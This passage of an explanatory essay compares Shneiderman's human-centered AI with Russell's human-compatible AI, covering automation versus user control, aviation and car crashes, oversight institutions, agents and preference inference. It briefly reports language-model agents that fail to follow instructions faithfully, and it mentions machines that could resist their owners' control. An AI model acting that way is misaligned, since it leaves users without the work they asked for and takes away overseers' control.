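*Degree of control* concerns how much help a person accepts with each part of a task. The photographer can turn the flash on or off, or leave it to the phone. Shneiderman would likewise treat each part of driving separately instead of assigning the whole car one level of automation. Parking can be highly automated, and so can lane-keeping in some circumstances. The driver chooses her speed and may let cruise control hold it. When an emergency vehicle is on the road, she needs full control because she may have to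 follow a police officer's hand signals.

*Time frames of control* distinguish what a machine does moment to moment from what people decide over longer periods. A phone continually adjusts its exposure, but the photographer chooses when to shoot and can crop the picture a week later. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth choose where the rovers explore. An aircraft has at least four time frames, from automatic engine adjustments every millisecond to maintenance decisions airline managers make from week to week.

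*Evolution of control* means that people hand over more control as a device improves. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly, and drivers took several decades to accept them. Drivers can still shift gears manually on a steep hill or an icy road.

For any single decision, automation still trades off against user control, since either the phone sets the focus or the photographer does. A device can offer a lot of both because a task like taking a picture contains many decisions, and people want to make only some of them. According to The Next Web, Shneiderman made a similar point to the website TechTalks, describing heavy automation of some tasks while people keep control over creative ones and matters of personal preference. Sheridan and Verplank's scale can therefore be right about each decision and still mislead people about the device as a whole. Designers also have to find out which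 decisions users want to keep. If they get this wrong, users can have plenty of controls and still be unable to do what they want.

### Too much automation and too much control

Boeing designed MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to prevent stalls. It relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software acted on false readings. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the pilots tried to pull up while the software kept pushing the nose down, and they did not know how to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people.

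Relying on one sensor would have been dangerous under any theory of human control. Shneiderman considers the crashes a case of *excessive automation* specifically because the designers believed the system could not fail. A designer who believes this has no reason to tell pilots about the system, and Boeing didn't. The pilots had the authority to fly the plane but lacked the knowledge to use that authority.

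A 2016 Tesla crash in Florida is less straightforward. The car's "Autopilot", which could keep to a lane and adjust its speed to the traffic ahead, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the highway, and the driver died. He nominally had a great deal of control, since he had a brake pedal and knew that the system was on. Shneiderman argues that the product's name overstated its abilities and that the designers let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. US safety investigators criticised companies for introducing automation "because we can" without considering the people who will use it.

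Shneiderman also warns of *excessive human control*, where a machine lets people make deadly mistakes that it could have prevented. His remedy is an interlock, a device that blocks an action when it would be dangerous. On some jets, pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. A breathalyser in a car can stop a drunk driver from starting the engine. Xu calls the two dangers over-automation and over-control.

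Deciding where over-control begins is harder. Shneiderman asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but he imagines a parent racing to hospital with an injured child, and he doesn't settle the question. The drunk driver's case is easier because other people are at risk. In both cases, someone other than the user sets the limits of her control, so the framework cannot rest on user control alone.

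### Measuring control

Shneiderman's 2020 paper lists anti-lock brakes, along with airbags, as a case of high automation and low human control. A few pages later, it includes them among examples that combine high automation with high control. Both descriptions make sense, since the brakes give drivers better control of the car even though drivers don't control the individual pulses. The brakes' position on the diagram therefore depends on whether "control" refers to the brakes or the car.

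Other writers also have trouble placing examples on the axes of automation and user control. Shneiderman cites spell-checking as a task that designers have automated while preserving user control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI work together, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both. Shneiderman also praises automation in surgical robots for helping surgeons make more precise incisions, whereas *Issues in Science and Technology* uses surgery with the da Vinci robot to illustrate high control and low automation.

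Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective, task-specific measures of both quantities. Even with such measures, a single number for control may be too crude. Cimolino (2022) surveyed 55 systems in which people and AI share control, in areas including driving, surgery and games, and derived several dimensions for describing such designs. Shneiderman's four types of control also suggest that one number is not enough, since a thermostat's owner may have complete control from season to season but none from minute to minute.

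Without a measure, nobody can test whether one design offers more control than another, and a company could claim high control for any product with many settings. The diagram is still useful for asking questions early. For example, a Boeing designer who had to write down what pilots controlled while MCAS was running would have found it difficult to answer.

Shneiderman's best examples are also mature products with narrow functions. A photographer sees the result at once, and a bad picture usually does no harm. Cameras and elevators have had decades of refinement, and people may have stopped buying designs they could not control, so the surviving products make combining high automation with high control look easier than it was. Shneiderman can reply that every mature product was once new, and the history of automatic transmissions supports him. He rated the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly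 automated but with inadequate human control, and proposed 2040 as a date for cars with enough of both. His examples establish that high automation and high control can go together, but they are weaker evidence that designers can achieve this in a new technology before it has done much harm.

### Four pairs of metaphors

Shneiderman thinks designers also go wrong because of how they picture AI. He objects when product designers adopt some researchers' goal of building machines that see, think and move like people, though he has no objection to that goal as science. He thinks a vision of technology that starts with machine autonomy is dangerous for people, societies and the environment.

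Shneiderman's book contrasts four pairs of metaphors, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) describes. Where other designers imagine an intelligent agent that thinks like a person, he wants a *supertool* that extends what its user can do. He would replace the robot teammate with a *tele-bot*, a machine that a person operates remotely. Many engineers try to give assurances about how an autonomous system will behave, whereas he would build a *control centre* from which people can supervise it. In place of the social robot, which looks like a person and makes conversation, he recommends an *active appliance*, such as an oven or thermostat that senses its surroundings and adjusts itself.

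The reviewer notes that the pairs overlap considerably. The pairs can also make Shneiderman and Russell seem further apart than they are. A thermostat is an agent in Russell's technical sense and an appliance in Shneiderman's, but the different labels don't reflect a disagreement about the thermostat. Shneiderman objects to designs that encourage people to treat software as a person. He argued publicly against software agents as early as 1997, in a debate with Pattie Maes of MIT.

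Some market evidence supports him. A largely hostile review of the book in The New Atlantis agrees with him about humanoid robots. Honda retired its robot Asimo in 2018, and a hotel in Nagasaki that had opened with robot staff had to hire more people to deal with complaints. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, by contrast, sold well, and its owner can use a phone to set cleaning schedules for different rooms. These cases suggest that a human shape adds little to a machine that carries bags or cleans floors, but they are weaker evidence about software that talks. Chatbots, which people use by holding a conversation, have since found a vastly larger market than humanoid robots ever did.

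Shneiderman also avoids the language of teammates because he holds that people and organisations are responsible for what their machines do, and that machines never are. A human colleague who books the wrong flight can apologise, pay for the ticket or lose her job, but a software assistant can't pay or be fired. If everyone calls the assistant the traveller's colleague, the company that sells it can more easily blame it for the mistake. Calling it a product makes it clearer that the traveller should ask the company for a refund. Shneiderman also argues that people should treat the deadly "human mistakes" of operators as design failures, and on this view the pilots of the 737 MAX were not the ones accountable for the crashes.

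### From user research to audit trails

Designers in this tradition watch people work to find out which decisions they want to keep. For a booking assistant, the designers might sit with a dozen travellers and notice that people who ask for the cheapest ticket often abandon it when they see how long the journey takes. The designers would then build a rough prototype that shows price and hours together, and ask other travellers to book a trip with it. If half of them still overlooked a nine-hour journey, the designers would change the screen and test it again. They would also keep checking after release, because customers do things that didn't come up in testing.

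Under Shneiderman's general rules for such screens, the interface should continuously display the objects that matter to the user, acknowledge each of her actions, show progress and confirm when a job is complete. An elevator follows most of these rules. The button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows which floor the car has reached, and a tone sounds when the doors open. Passengers know nothing about the algorithm that decides which car to send and have little need to.

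Shneiderman applies the same thinking to explanations. Many researchers try to make AI systems explain their decisions afterwards, such as why a bank rejected a mortgage application. In a 2021 viewpoint for Communications of the ACM, he suggests adding interfaces that let people explore the possible decisions, so that the outcome does not surprise them. A mortgage applicant could reduce the amount she wants to borrow, or lengthen the term, and see when the answer changes. She would then be using the bank's software herself, but she would still have no say over the rule the bank applies.

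He also wants audit trails for the failures that still happen, which he calls a "flight data recorder for every robot". The software would record what it did, so that analysts could reconstruct failures and near misses and improve the design or the training. He points to the sudden crashes that high-speed trading algorithms have caused in financial markets. Those crashes cost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers could often repair that damage with adequate logs of the trades, but logs can't reverse a death.

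### People other than the user

A good interface helps the person using it, but AI systems also affect people who aren't using them, such as mortgage applicants, pedestrians in front of self-driving cars and people whose faces police cameras scan. These people need other protections, which Shneiderman looks for in institutions. His 2021 viewpoint article makes fifteen recommendations, five each for software teams, the organisations that employ them and the industry around them. His book includes government regulation as a fourth layer.

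The team keeps audit trails, tests the software on data suited to each use, and checks it for racial, gender and other biases. Managers are supposed to build a safety culture by hiring and training for safety, reporting failures and near misses openly, and reviewing them regularly, as hospitals do. Outside the company, accounting firms could audit AI projects as they audit financial statements. Insurers could refuse to cover systems below a certain standard, much as they have helped enforce building codes. Regulators can compel companies to adopt these practices if they would otherwise ignore them. Shneiderman argues that careful regulation accelerated innovation in car safety and fuel efficiency.

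His most persuasive example is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that got large technology companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years. Its pressure also influenced several companies' decisions in 2020 to stop selling such products to police agencies. The people these products misidentified did not operate them, and giving the police better controls would not have helped those people much.

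Sceptics doubt that companies under pressure from deadlines and competitors will keep up a safety culture for long. Shneiderman replies that companies can publish annual safety reports, with standard measures and independent oversight, but he concedes that organisations may take years to make serious commitments. He also reports a worry that industry leaders dominate the professional bodies that write voluntary standards and may push for weak ones.

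A reviewer in *The New Atlantis* criticizes the programme more broadly. The reviewer regards the layers as bureaucracy and asks who would supervise the "bias testing leader" Shneiderman wants on each team, and what that person should mean by fairness. The complaint about bureaucracy seems overdone, since much of aviation safety depends on paperwork. The question about fairness is harder to dismiss. Shneiderman explains who should check a lending algorithm, but two honest auditors with different ideas of fair lending could reach opposite verdicts on it. Russell leaves the same gap by not specifying how his machine would weigh different people's preferences.

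As car technology improves, Shneiderman expects drivers to need less control, while regional centres like those for air traffic supervise thousands of vehicles. He suggests that police, fire and ambulance crews might be able to take control of cars near them. The reviewer also found this plan odd, since human control would remain high on an axis that measures how much control people have but not who has it, even though a good deal of it would pass from the driver to officials.

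In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Gloria Andrada doubts that every culture values self-efficacy and autonomy as highly as Shneiderman does, or understands them in the same way. She also points out that he includes protecting the environment among the goals of HCAI without considering the environmental impact of AI systems themselves. Correspondents in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, would involve local communities in design, which might at least reveal disagreements about values before a product is finished.

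Aviation is Shneiderman's model for much of this, and he names the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of independent oversight. The agency had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its fatal crashes. The response to the crashes supports his model, since investigators found out what had gone wrong and regulators grounded the fleet. Institutions that learn from accidents can make a technology very safe over time, but only if enough people survive the accidents to learn from them. Russell's control problem concerns machines whose first serious failure might be irreversible, so learning from that failure would come too late.

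### Agents that carry out whole projects

Shneiderman developed his framework before companies began selling agents based on language models. These agents take a goal in ordinary words, plan the steps and carry them out using other software. An IEEE Computer Society article on trends for 2026 describes users moving from step-by-step control to delegating whole goals. The word "tool" doesn't fit these agents well. A photographer can see what her camera is about to do, but someone who asks an agent to reorganise the company's customer records has approved hundreds of actions that neither the user nor the designer has listed.

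*AI & Humans*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, raises a related difficulty. It describes agents that fail to follow instructions faithfully or waste time on pointless work, and reports that the people who get the most from the technology find its behaviour remarkably human. The resemblance grows when groups of agents have to cooperate. Managers may therefore learn more about supervising agents from managing people than from operating appliances. That does not make an agent responsible for anything, and Shneiderman could accept the management advice while still holding the manufacturer responsible.

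He also has a precedent in the Mars rovers, which carry out instructions without step-by-step direction. But NASA's engineers know what a rover can do and have tested it for years, whereas a language-model agent can attempt almost anything its software permits. Tsamados and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Ethics*, find that supervisory control has conceptual as well as practical problems when applied to systems based on *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models.

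Researchers have adapted HCAI to such systems in two main ways. Some relax Shneiderman's rule about teammates. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describes AI collaborators that monitor their users' intentions and emotional states. He acknowledges Shneiderman's concern that thinking of AI as a collaborator could lead people to lose control, and responds with the rule that humans keep the final decision. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* likewise lets people decide how an agent adapts to them. The rule is sensible, but having authority does not ensure control. The pilots of the 737 MAX had authority, and a manager who approves an agent's plan because she has no time to read it has also made the final decision.

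Other researchers stay closer to ordinary interface design. For more than 35 years, interface designers have followed the principle that users should have an easy way to stop or undo an action. Hannah Cohoon (2026), writing on a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory website, applies this principle to agents. For an agent, it means a stop button, a way to return to an earlier point in a conversation and branch off from there, and version control, which lets programmers restore earlier copies of their code. She also recommends sliders and similar settings that users can adjust before the agent starts, to limit what it may do.

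These controls suit programming well because code is easy to restore. They are weaker once an agent has sent an email or paid for a flight, so designers need to put reversible steps first. The booking assistant could, for instance, hold a seat until midnight and leave the payment to the traveller. An agent that stopped for approval before every step would be safer still, but it would waste much of the time it was supposed to save. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* gives low ratings for both automation and control to an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting.

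*The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, revives the control centre for this purpose. Several agents write code, run tests and review the results while a person directs them. *The Control Room* argues that such work is now limited by how much of it the person can understand well enough to steer, rather than by how much the agents can produce. That is a serious difficulty for a programme whose designs are supposed to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. If an agent does a team's work in an afternoon, its supervisor has a team's work to check, and experiments on human oversight give mixed evidence on whether she can do it.

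## Why similar names came to cover different research

Russell and Shneiderman gave their approaches similar names because both thought AI researchers measured progress by what machines could do and paid too little attention to the people affected. But they had different failures in mind. Russell asked what would happen if researchers built very capable machines and gave them the wrong objective, while Shneiderman asked why automated products so often fail the people who use them.

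### Where the names came from

Russell's label came into use with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). The grant came from its programme on risks from advanced AI, which belongs to the same group as its work on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy hoped that a center at a major university would make AI safety easier to study and more respectable. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. The founding team consisted mostly of computer scientists, along with the psychologist Tom Griffiths. The proposed research topics included learning people's values from text and video and coping with human inconsistency, but none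 concerned interface design.

Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the center would train machines to understand what a person really wants, instead of relying only on the machines' initial programming. Her example was the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell told her he was glad to make a serious attempt at what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age".

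"Human-centered" has a longer and vaguer history. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) dates human-centered technology to the 1980s, when designers reacted against putting technology first. Psychologists were then studying how pilots worked with automated cockpits, and the HFES reviewer found that Shneiderman's book echoed many points people in their field had been making for 40 years.

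The phrase "human-centered AI" was still rare when the Berkeley center opened. Shneiderman counted 12 citations for it on Google Scholar in 2017, 49 in 2019 and 1,524 in 2022. Stanford University launched its Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) in 2019. Xu credits the first systematic frameworks to his own 2019 paper and Shneiderman's 2020 paper.

Shneiderman then did much to spread the term. In *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, a short history from 2023, he recalls that he started sending notes to a few dozen colleagues in March 2021 and had more than 3,000 subscribers two years later. In February 2022, the month his book came out, he posted a Wikipedia article on HCAI, which an administrator removed with the comment "not really notable yet".

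Given these dates, neither man probably chose his label in response to the other's. Russell's center was named before HCAI was a recognisable movement, and Shneiderman was extending a tradition older than the center.

### Midas and the 737 MAX

Shneiderman's book opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, according to Killoran and Park's review, *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*. Russell likes to begin with King Midas, who knew exactly what his new power did. It worked as he had specified, but he had made the wrong wish. On the 737 MAX, the pilots, passengers and designers all clearly wanted the plane to stay in the air, but the software had the wrong value for the angle of the wing, and the pilots didn't know what the software was doing.

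Uncertainty about the pilots' preferences would not have corrected MCAS's faulty sensor reading. In the notation of the assistance game, MCAS had the wrong value for the state *s*, while Russell's machine is uncertain about the human's preferences, θ. A more sophisticated system might have treated the pilots' pulling on the controls as evidence that the reading was wrong, but the basic game excludes this because it assumes that both players see the true state. Better cockpit displays, in turn, would not have solved Midas's problem, which was that he asked for the wrong thing.

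Four differences follow from these starting points.

| | Human-compatible AI | Human-centered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who "the human" is | Anyone with preferences about the future | A person using a product, often at work |
| Where the remedy sits | In the machine's objective | In the interface and the institutions around it |
| What counts as success | A theorem that the machine will benefit people, under stated assumptions | A measured improvement in what people can do |
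| What AI is expected to become | Machines more capable than people | More powerful tools |

The first row matters most when a machine affects several groups at once. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports a case from Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University, who studied automation in hotels and casinos with the labour union Unite Here. After one casino replaced its bartenders with automated systems, the cocktail servers complained of slow machines, poor drinks and lower tips. They also said they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination.

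A designer in Shneiderman's tradition would probably start by watching the servers for a few shifts, which would reveal the slow machine and the awkward orders, and the designer could fix both. For Russell, the preferences of the guests, servers, owners and former bartenders all count, so a machine serving them would need some way to weigh a server's tips against the owner's wage bill. His definition includes the former bartenders even though they no longer use anything a designer could improve. But the designer could fix the servers' problems while Russell's researchers were still working out how to weigh everyone's preferences.

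Some people who work on HCAI also want to consider more than a system's users. At the same conference James Landay, then vice director of the Stanford institute, proposed analysing every system at the level of its users, the surrounding community and society. A self-driving car needs a console its owner can read, and must also be safe for cyclists. Landay cited a Texas study predicting that such cars would worsen congestion because people would move farther from work. He asked whether the money might be better spent on public transport, a question that testing with drivers would not have raised.

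The two programmes also collect different kinds of evidence. To evaluate a booking assistant, Russell's group would try to prove that an assistant with a certain prior never does worse, on average, by asking the traveller first. Shneiderman's would have sixty travellers use it, then count how many got the flight they wanted, how long they took and how many could explain what the assistant had done. The proof covers every traveller who satisfies its assumptions, but real travellers may not satisfy them. The test avoids that problem by observing real travellers, but it covers only sixty of them and the current version of the software.

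Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research argued at the Stanford conference that accuracy is a poor substitute for either. In her example, a Palestinian man posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and he was arrested. A standard accuracy score would count this as one mistranslated phrase. Amershi wants researchers to focus less on what models can do and more on what people can do with them. Her example also supports Russell's case, since a system that treats every mistranslation as equally bad has the same defect he found in photo-labelling software.

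### Expectations about future AI

The difference in the last row of the table explains much of the rest. Russell expects machines to become more intelligent than people. In a 2022 interview with HIIT, *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, he said that the future of the human race would be at stake if such machines had the wrong objectives. To someone who believes this, improving the controls on today's products looks secondary.

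Shneiderman doesn't organise his work around any such event. In his 2023 history, he praises the paper "How AI Fails Us", which calls artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) a "poorly defined" dream. The paper favours collaborative projects such as Wikipedia and open-source software. Shneiderman instead writes about supertools that will give people superpowers. He accepts that people may use them maliciously, but attributes that danger to the users.

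After ChatGPT's release, Shneiderman and Russell supported different kinds of pause. Shneiderman found ChatGPT impressive as a supertool but wanted stronger protection against fabrications and abusive language. He sided with people who would have paused its dissemination while development continued. In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Each pause fits its supporter's view of the danger. If the harm comes from people using a flawed product, it makes sense to hold back the release while improving it, but developing a sufficiently capable machine further may itself be risky if a machine with the wrong objective is dangerous even before release.

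But neither programme depends entirely on its founder's forecast. Social media algorithms cause problems even though they are far less intelligent than people, and people supervising a very intelligent machine would still need a display they could understand. The forecasts matter more for dividing a limited research budget or deciding how much to rely on learning from accidents.

Russell and Shneiderman are closer in their hopes for AI. Russell told HIIT that AI could, at the highest level, be "an intelligence amplifier for humans", and that it might help people cure diseases and give everyone a better education.

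### What each has said about the other's ground

Russell gave the HIIT interview before his keynote at the March 2022 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, an annual meeting for people who work on both AI and interface design. Shneiderman had taught a tutorial on HCAI at the same conference a year earlier. Russell said he saw a lot of overlap with what researchers in human-computer interaction were thinking. He added that human-centered AI or computing had been around for a long time, "but now we are trying to give it a ...". He meant the kind of machine his first two principles describe.

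Russell gave the menu as an example of the overlap. A menu lets a person tell a computer what she wants in a restricted form, and Russell observed that much of the communication between people and ordinary interfaces is about preferences. The example fits the assistance game because putting a menu on the screen amounts to choosing A^H, the set of actions open to the person.

However, the game takes A^H as given and assumes that the person can see the state of the world, while interface designers spend much of their time deciding what a person can do and see. Suppose a traveller values an hour saved at 20 euros, and the direct flight to Lisbon costs 16 euros more for each hour it saves. She is better off flying direct, but if the screen shows her the prices and hides the journey times, she will pick the cheaper ticket. Her choice is then misleading evidence, and an assistant that assumes she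 saw everything will infer, with correct mathematics, that she values an hour at less than 16 euros. It will carry this mistake into her next trip.

A modeller could fix this by adding a variable for what the traveller noticed, and could add others for how tired she is or whether she is forgetting how to plan a trip herself. But choosing sensible values for these variables requires knowing how people's attention and skills change in practice, which is what HCAI researchers study. Responsibility is even harder to include because the game has no player representing the company that sold the assistant. The technical meaning that Russell said his group was trying to develop therefore covers one part of the older notion, which is finding out what people want and acting on it.

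"Human-centered" already had at least one other technical meaning when Russell proposed to supply one. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which appeared three months before the interview, defines a human-centered AI agent in technical terms and claims to be, as far as its writers knew, the first to take such a foundational approach. It designs the agent around its environment, including the social setting in which the agent works.

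Shneiderman describes Russell less generously. He separates emulating people from developing useful products, and in 2020 he cited Russell among the researchers who pursue emulation.

This misdescribes Russell's definition of intelligence, which does not require a machine to resemble a person. By his standard, satellite navigation is intelligent to the extent that it gets the driver to the destination, even though it searches thousands of possible routes in a way no driver could copy. He also does not want machines to take over every human role. He told HIIT that people may not want machines in interpersonal work such as childcare, and he hoped that such jobs would become better paid.

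The classification makes more sense if "emulation" includes matching or surpassing what people can do, by whatever method. Russell does expect AI researchers to achieve that, and his programme prepares for it, but preparing for an outcome doesn't imply favouring it. Shneiderman's side would have a better objection to the autonomy of Russell's machine, which still works out for itself what to do and usually does it, asking only when the answer is worth the interruption. Shneiderman would rather have a person operating the machine.

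Shneiderman and Russell do not appear to have debated this at length. Shneiderman's history of his discussion group, which covers 100 notes and about 120,000 words, describes his exchanges with Mica Endsley, who defends the idea of AI as a teammate, and with Michael Muller on treating machines as if they were human. It mentions no debate with Russell, but Shneiderman apologises there for leaving people out, so the two may still have corresponded.

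The silence between the two fields may be partly due to their separate academic circles. In *Educational Efforts on AI and HCI*, Shneiderman (2021) collected university courses that combined AI and human-computer interaction. He reported finding none at Berkeley, though he said there might be some, and he did not mention Russell's center there. He also wrote that the courses on his list came from the human-computer interaction side and that many AI researchers seemed reluctant to join in.

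### How much "human-centered" covers

Russell could describe his work as a version of human-centered AI partly because the term is so loose. Capel and Brereton reviewed the literature in 2023 and found "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to design or evaluate human-centered AI. They sorted the research into four clusters: explaining AI systems, designing and evaluating them, teaming people with AI, and ethics. Shneiderman rejects the teammate metaphor, so he would have little sympathy with the research on teaming. Capel and Brereton selected papers that used "human-centered AI", "human-centered machine learning" or a variation, so a paper on assistance games would have qualified only if it used one of those phrases.

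They also proposed a new definition, but the discussion continued. In 2025, Schmager and co-authors published another review of what defines the field, and *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* extracted 78 attributes from existing definitions, including empathy, attention to human limitations, and the use of feedback from users throughout development. Almost any product has some of these attributes, so a company can usually find a definition that its software already meets.

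Some meanings of "human-centered AI" conflict. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) compares definitions from researchers, IBM and the European Union. IBM's is close to Shneiderman's and emphasizes amplifying human abilities and preserving human control, while the EU's rests on fundamental rights and human dignity. Guest also finds a meaning that uses human performance as the benchmark for AI. By that standard, software that interprets scans as well as a radiologist is successful human-centered AI, even if the hospital then dismisses the radiologist. Shneiderman built his programme in opposition to that kind of replacement.

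Guest objects that if AI always involves machines appearing to do some human mental work, then all of it already concerns people, and calling one kind "human-centered" doesn't separate it from the rest. Guest would examine how a device affects a particular user's abilities. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but it can stop a child from learning how. The same calculator can have both effects, which is a good reason to doubt that "human-centered" can describe a product by itself.

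Stanford has also used the label for an argument about economics. In Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that businesses put too much effort into automating existing jobs and too little into helping people do new things. His colleague Michael Spence points out that tax policy favours companies that install machines over companies that hire workers. This is an argument for augmentation, but the remedy would be a change in tax policy rather than a better interface or an AI system that is uncertain about its objective.

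The label "human-centered AI" also attracts money. Ten foundations committed $500 million over five years to AI that puts human interests first. *Philanthropies Back Human-Centered AI* (2025), published in Issues in Science and Technology, linked the commitment to Shneiderman's vision. The commitment is about 90 times the grant that launched Russell's center, although a goal that broad could also cover much research on human-compatible AI.

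The textbook section *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* puts both names under one heading and presents Bostrom's paperclip machine, mortgage decisions and self-driving cars as concerns about human control. This is reasonable in an introduction for students, but it leaves out the difference between a machine that resists its owner's control and a driver who fails to exercise control because he has fallen asleep. Alan Mackworth, who co-wrote the textbook, also endorsed Shneiderman's book and was familiar with the human-centered side, so the shared heading is weak evidence that AI researchers in general regard the two programmes as one.

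## Should a machine infer what people want or be told?

Shneiderman was arguing about this question long before Russell proposed the assistance game. In early 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences on interface design, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out both positions. Maes built *software agents*, programs that learn a user's interests and act on them without waiting for a command. She compared them to a travel agent who buys a client's ticket because he knows what she likes. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, changes them in small reversible steps and sees each result immediately.

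### The 1997 debates

Maes argued that people would have to delegate because they had too much to keep track of. Around 1977, a computer held only the files its owner had put there. By 1997 it also gave access to the web, which changed constantly and which nobody had organised, and many computer users had no training. Better interfaces would not solve this, since people don't want to do some jobs at all. Maes said she wouldn't repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface.

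Her laboratory's agent Letizia watched what a user read and looked ahead through the links on each page. A scuba diver browsing an entertainment site might learn of pages about diving in Florida a few links away, which she would not have known to ask for. Kasbah, another of the laboratory's agents, sold second-hand goods. Its owner might tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold out for most of two months before cutting the price. Kasbah acted alone, but its owner had told it what to do, so a machine doesn't always have to infer what people want in order to act for them.

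Shneiderman, who had spoken first, made his case with demonstrations. One program displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity, with sliders to narrow them down. Another plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited far longer. The plot also showed odd lines of dots that at first looked like a bug. Clicking on them revealed young people whom police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such a discovery. The example is strong because nobody had set out to find those lines, so neither a command nor a record of the analysts' past interests would have led a machine to them.

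Shneiderman also worried about responsibility. Operators of cockpits and nuclear plants, he said, tend to switch off automation in an emergency if they cannot predict what it will do, even when it might have helped. In 2021, looking back on the debates, he wrote that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate its behaviour because they are responsible for the outcome. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but didn't see why this was harder than with other software.

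Shneiderman took another example from a mishap at the second debate. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was an agent of sorts. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera and suggested that the manufacturer might deserve some too.

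By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than its title suggests. Maes said that agents complement a good interface and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, provided that what the user saw remained predictable. Maes thought they disagreed partly because Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people on the web. She had also chosen tasks such as suggesting web pages because mistakes would do little harm.

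### Two kinds of mistake

The best argument for inference is that people cannot list everything they care about. A trip has perhaps twenty features that might matter to a traveller, including the airport, the luggage allowance and when she has to get up. Even if each feature had only two options, there would be more than a million combinations. Few people would state a preference for all twenty features to book one flight, and the traveller to Lisbon didn't even think to mention the length of the journey.

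Direct control makes mistakes easier to see. If the traveller limits the journey to three hours and every flight disappears from the screen, she knows what she did and moves the slider. But suppose an assistant stops showing her evening flights because she once cancelled one. She had cancelled because her child was ill. She now sees three reasonable morning flights and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

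Maes recommended giving users access to the agent's model of them, and Shneiderman praised the idea but complained that few agents did this. The traveller could then find "avoids evening flights" on a list and delete it. This works if the assistant stores its conclusions as sentences, but it is harder if they are spread across the weights of a neural network.

*From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviews only work in which users' interaction with AI was explicit, intentional and informed. It excludes inferring someone's interest in a product from her activity, because she might not know that she is providing information. Russell would count the same activity as evidence of her preferences. He could accept that she ought to know the machine is using it, but his three principles do not require the machine to tell her.

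### The same choice can have different causes

Inference faces a more basic difficulty because behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose Clara and Dora both choose a nine-hour journey to Lisbon for 180 euros over a four-hour flight for 260. Clara values an hour at 5 euros and weighs the options correctly. Dora values an hour at 30 euros but pays so little attention to journey times that she gives each hour only a sixth of its proper weight.

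| | Cheap ticket, as she weighs it | Direct flight, as she weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 180 + 5 × 9 = 225 | 260 + 5 × 4 = 280 |
| Dora | 180 + (30 ÷ 6) × 9 = 225 | 260 + (30 ÷ 6) × 4 = 280 |

Clara is 55 euros better off with the cheap ticket, while Dora is 70 euros worse off. An assistant should book different flights for them, but it can't tell them apart by watching them choose. Since a sixth of 30 is 5, they would make the same choice between any two flights.

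Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour, or policy, is then

π = p(R)

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Even a machine that could predict everything a person did would therefore be unable to infer what she wanted from her behaviour alone. If one pair of planner and reward function (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does a pair in which she wants the exact opposite and always picks what she likes least.

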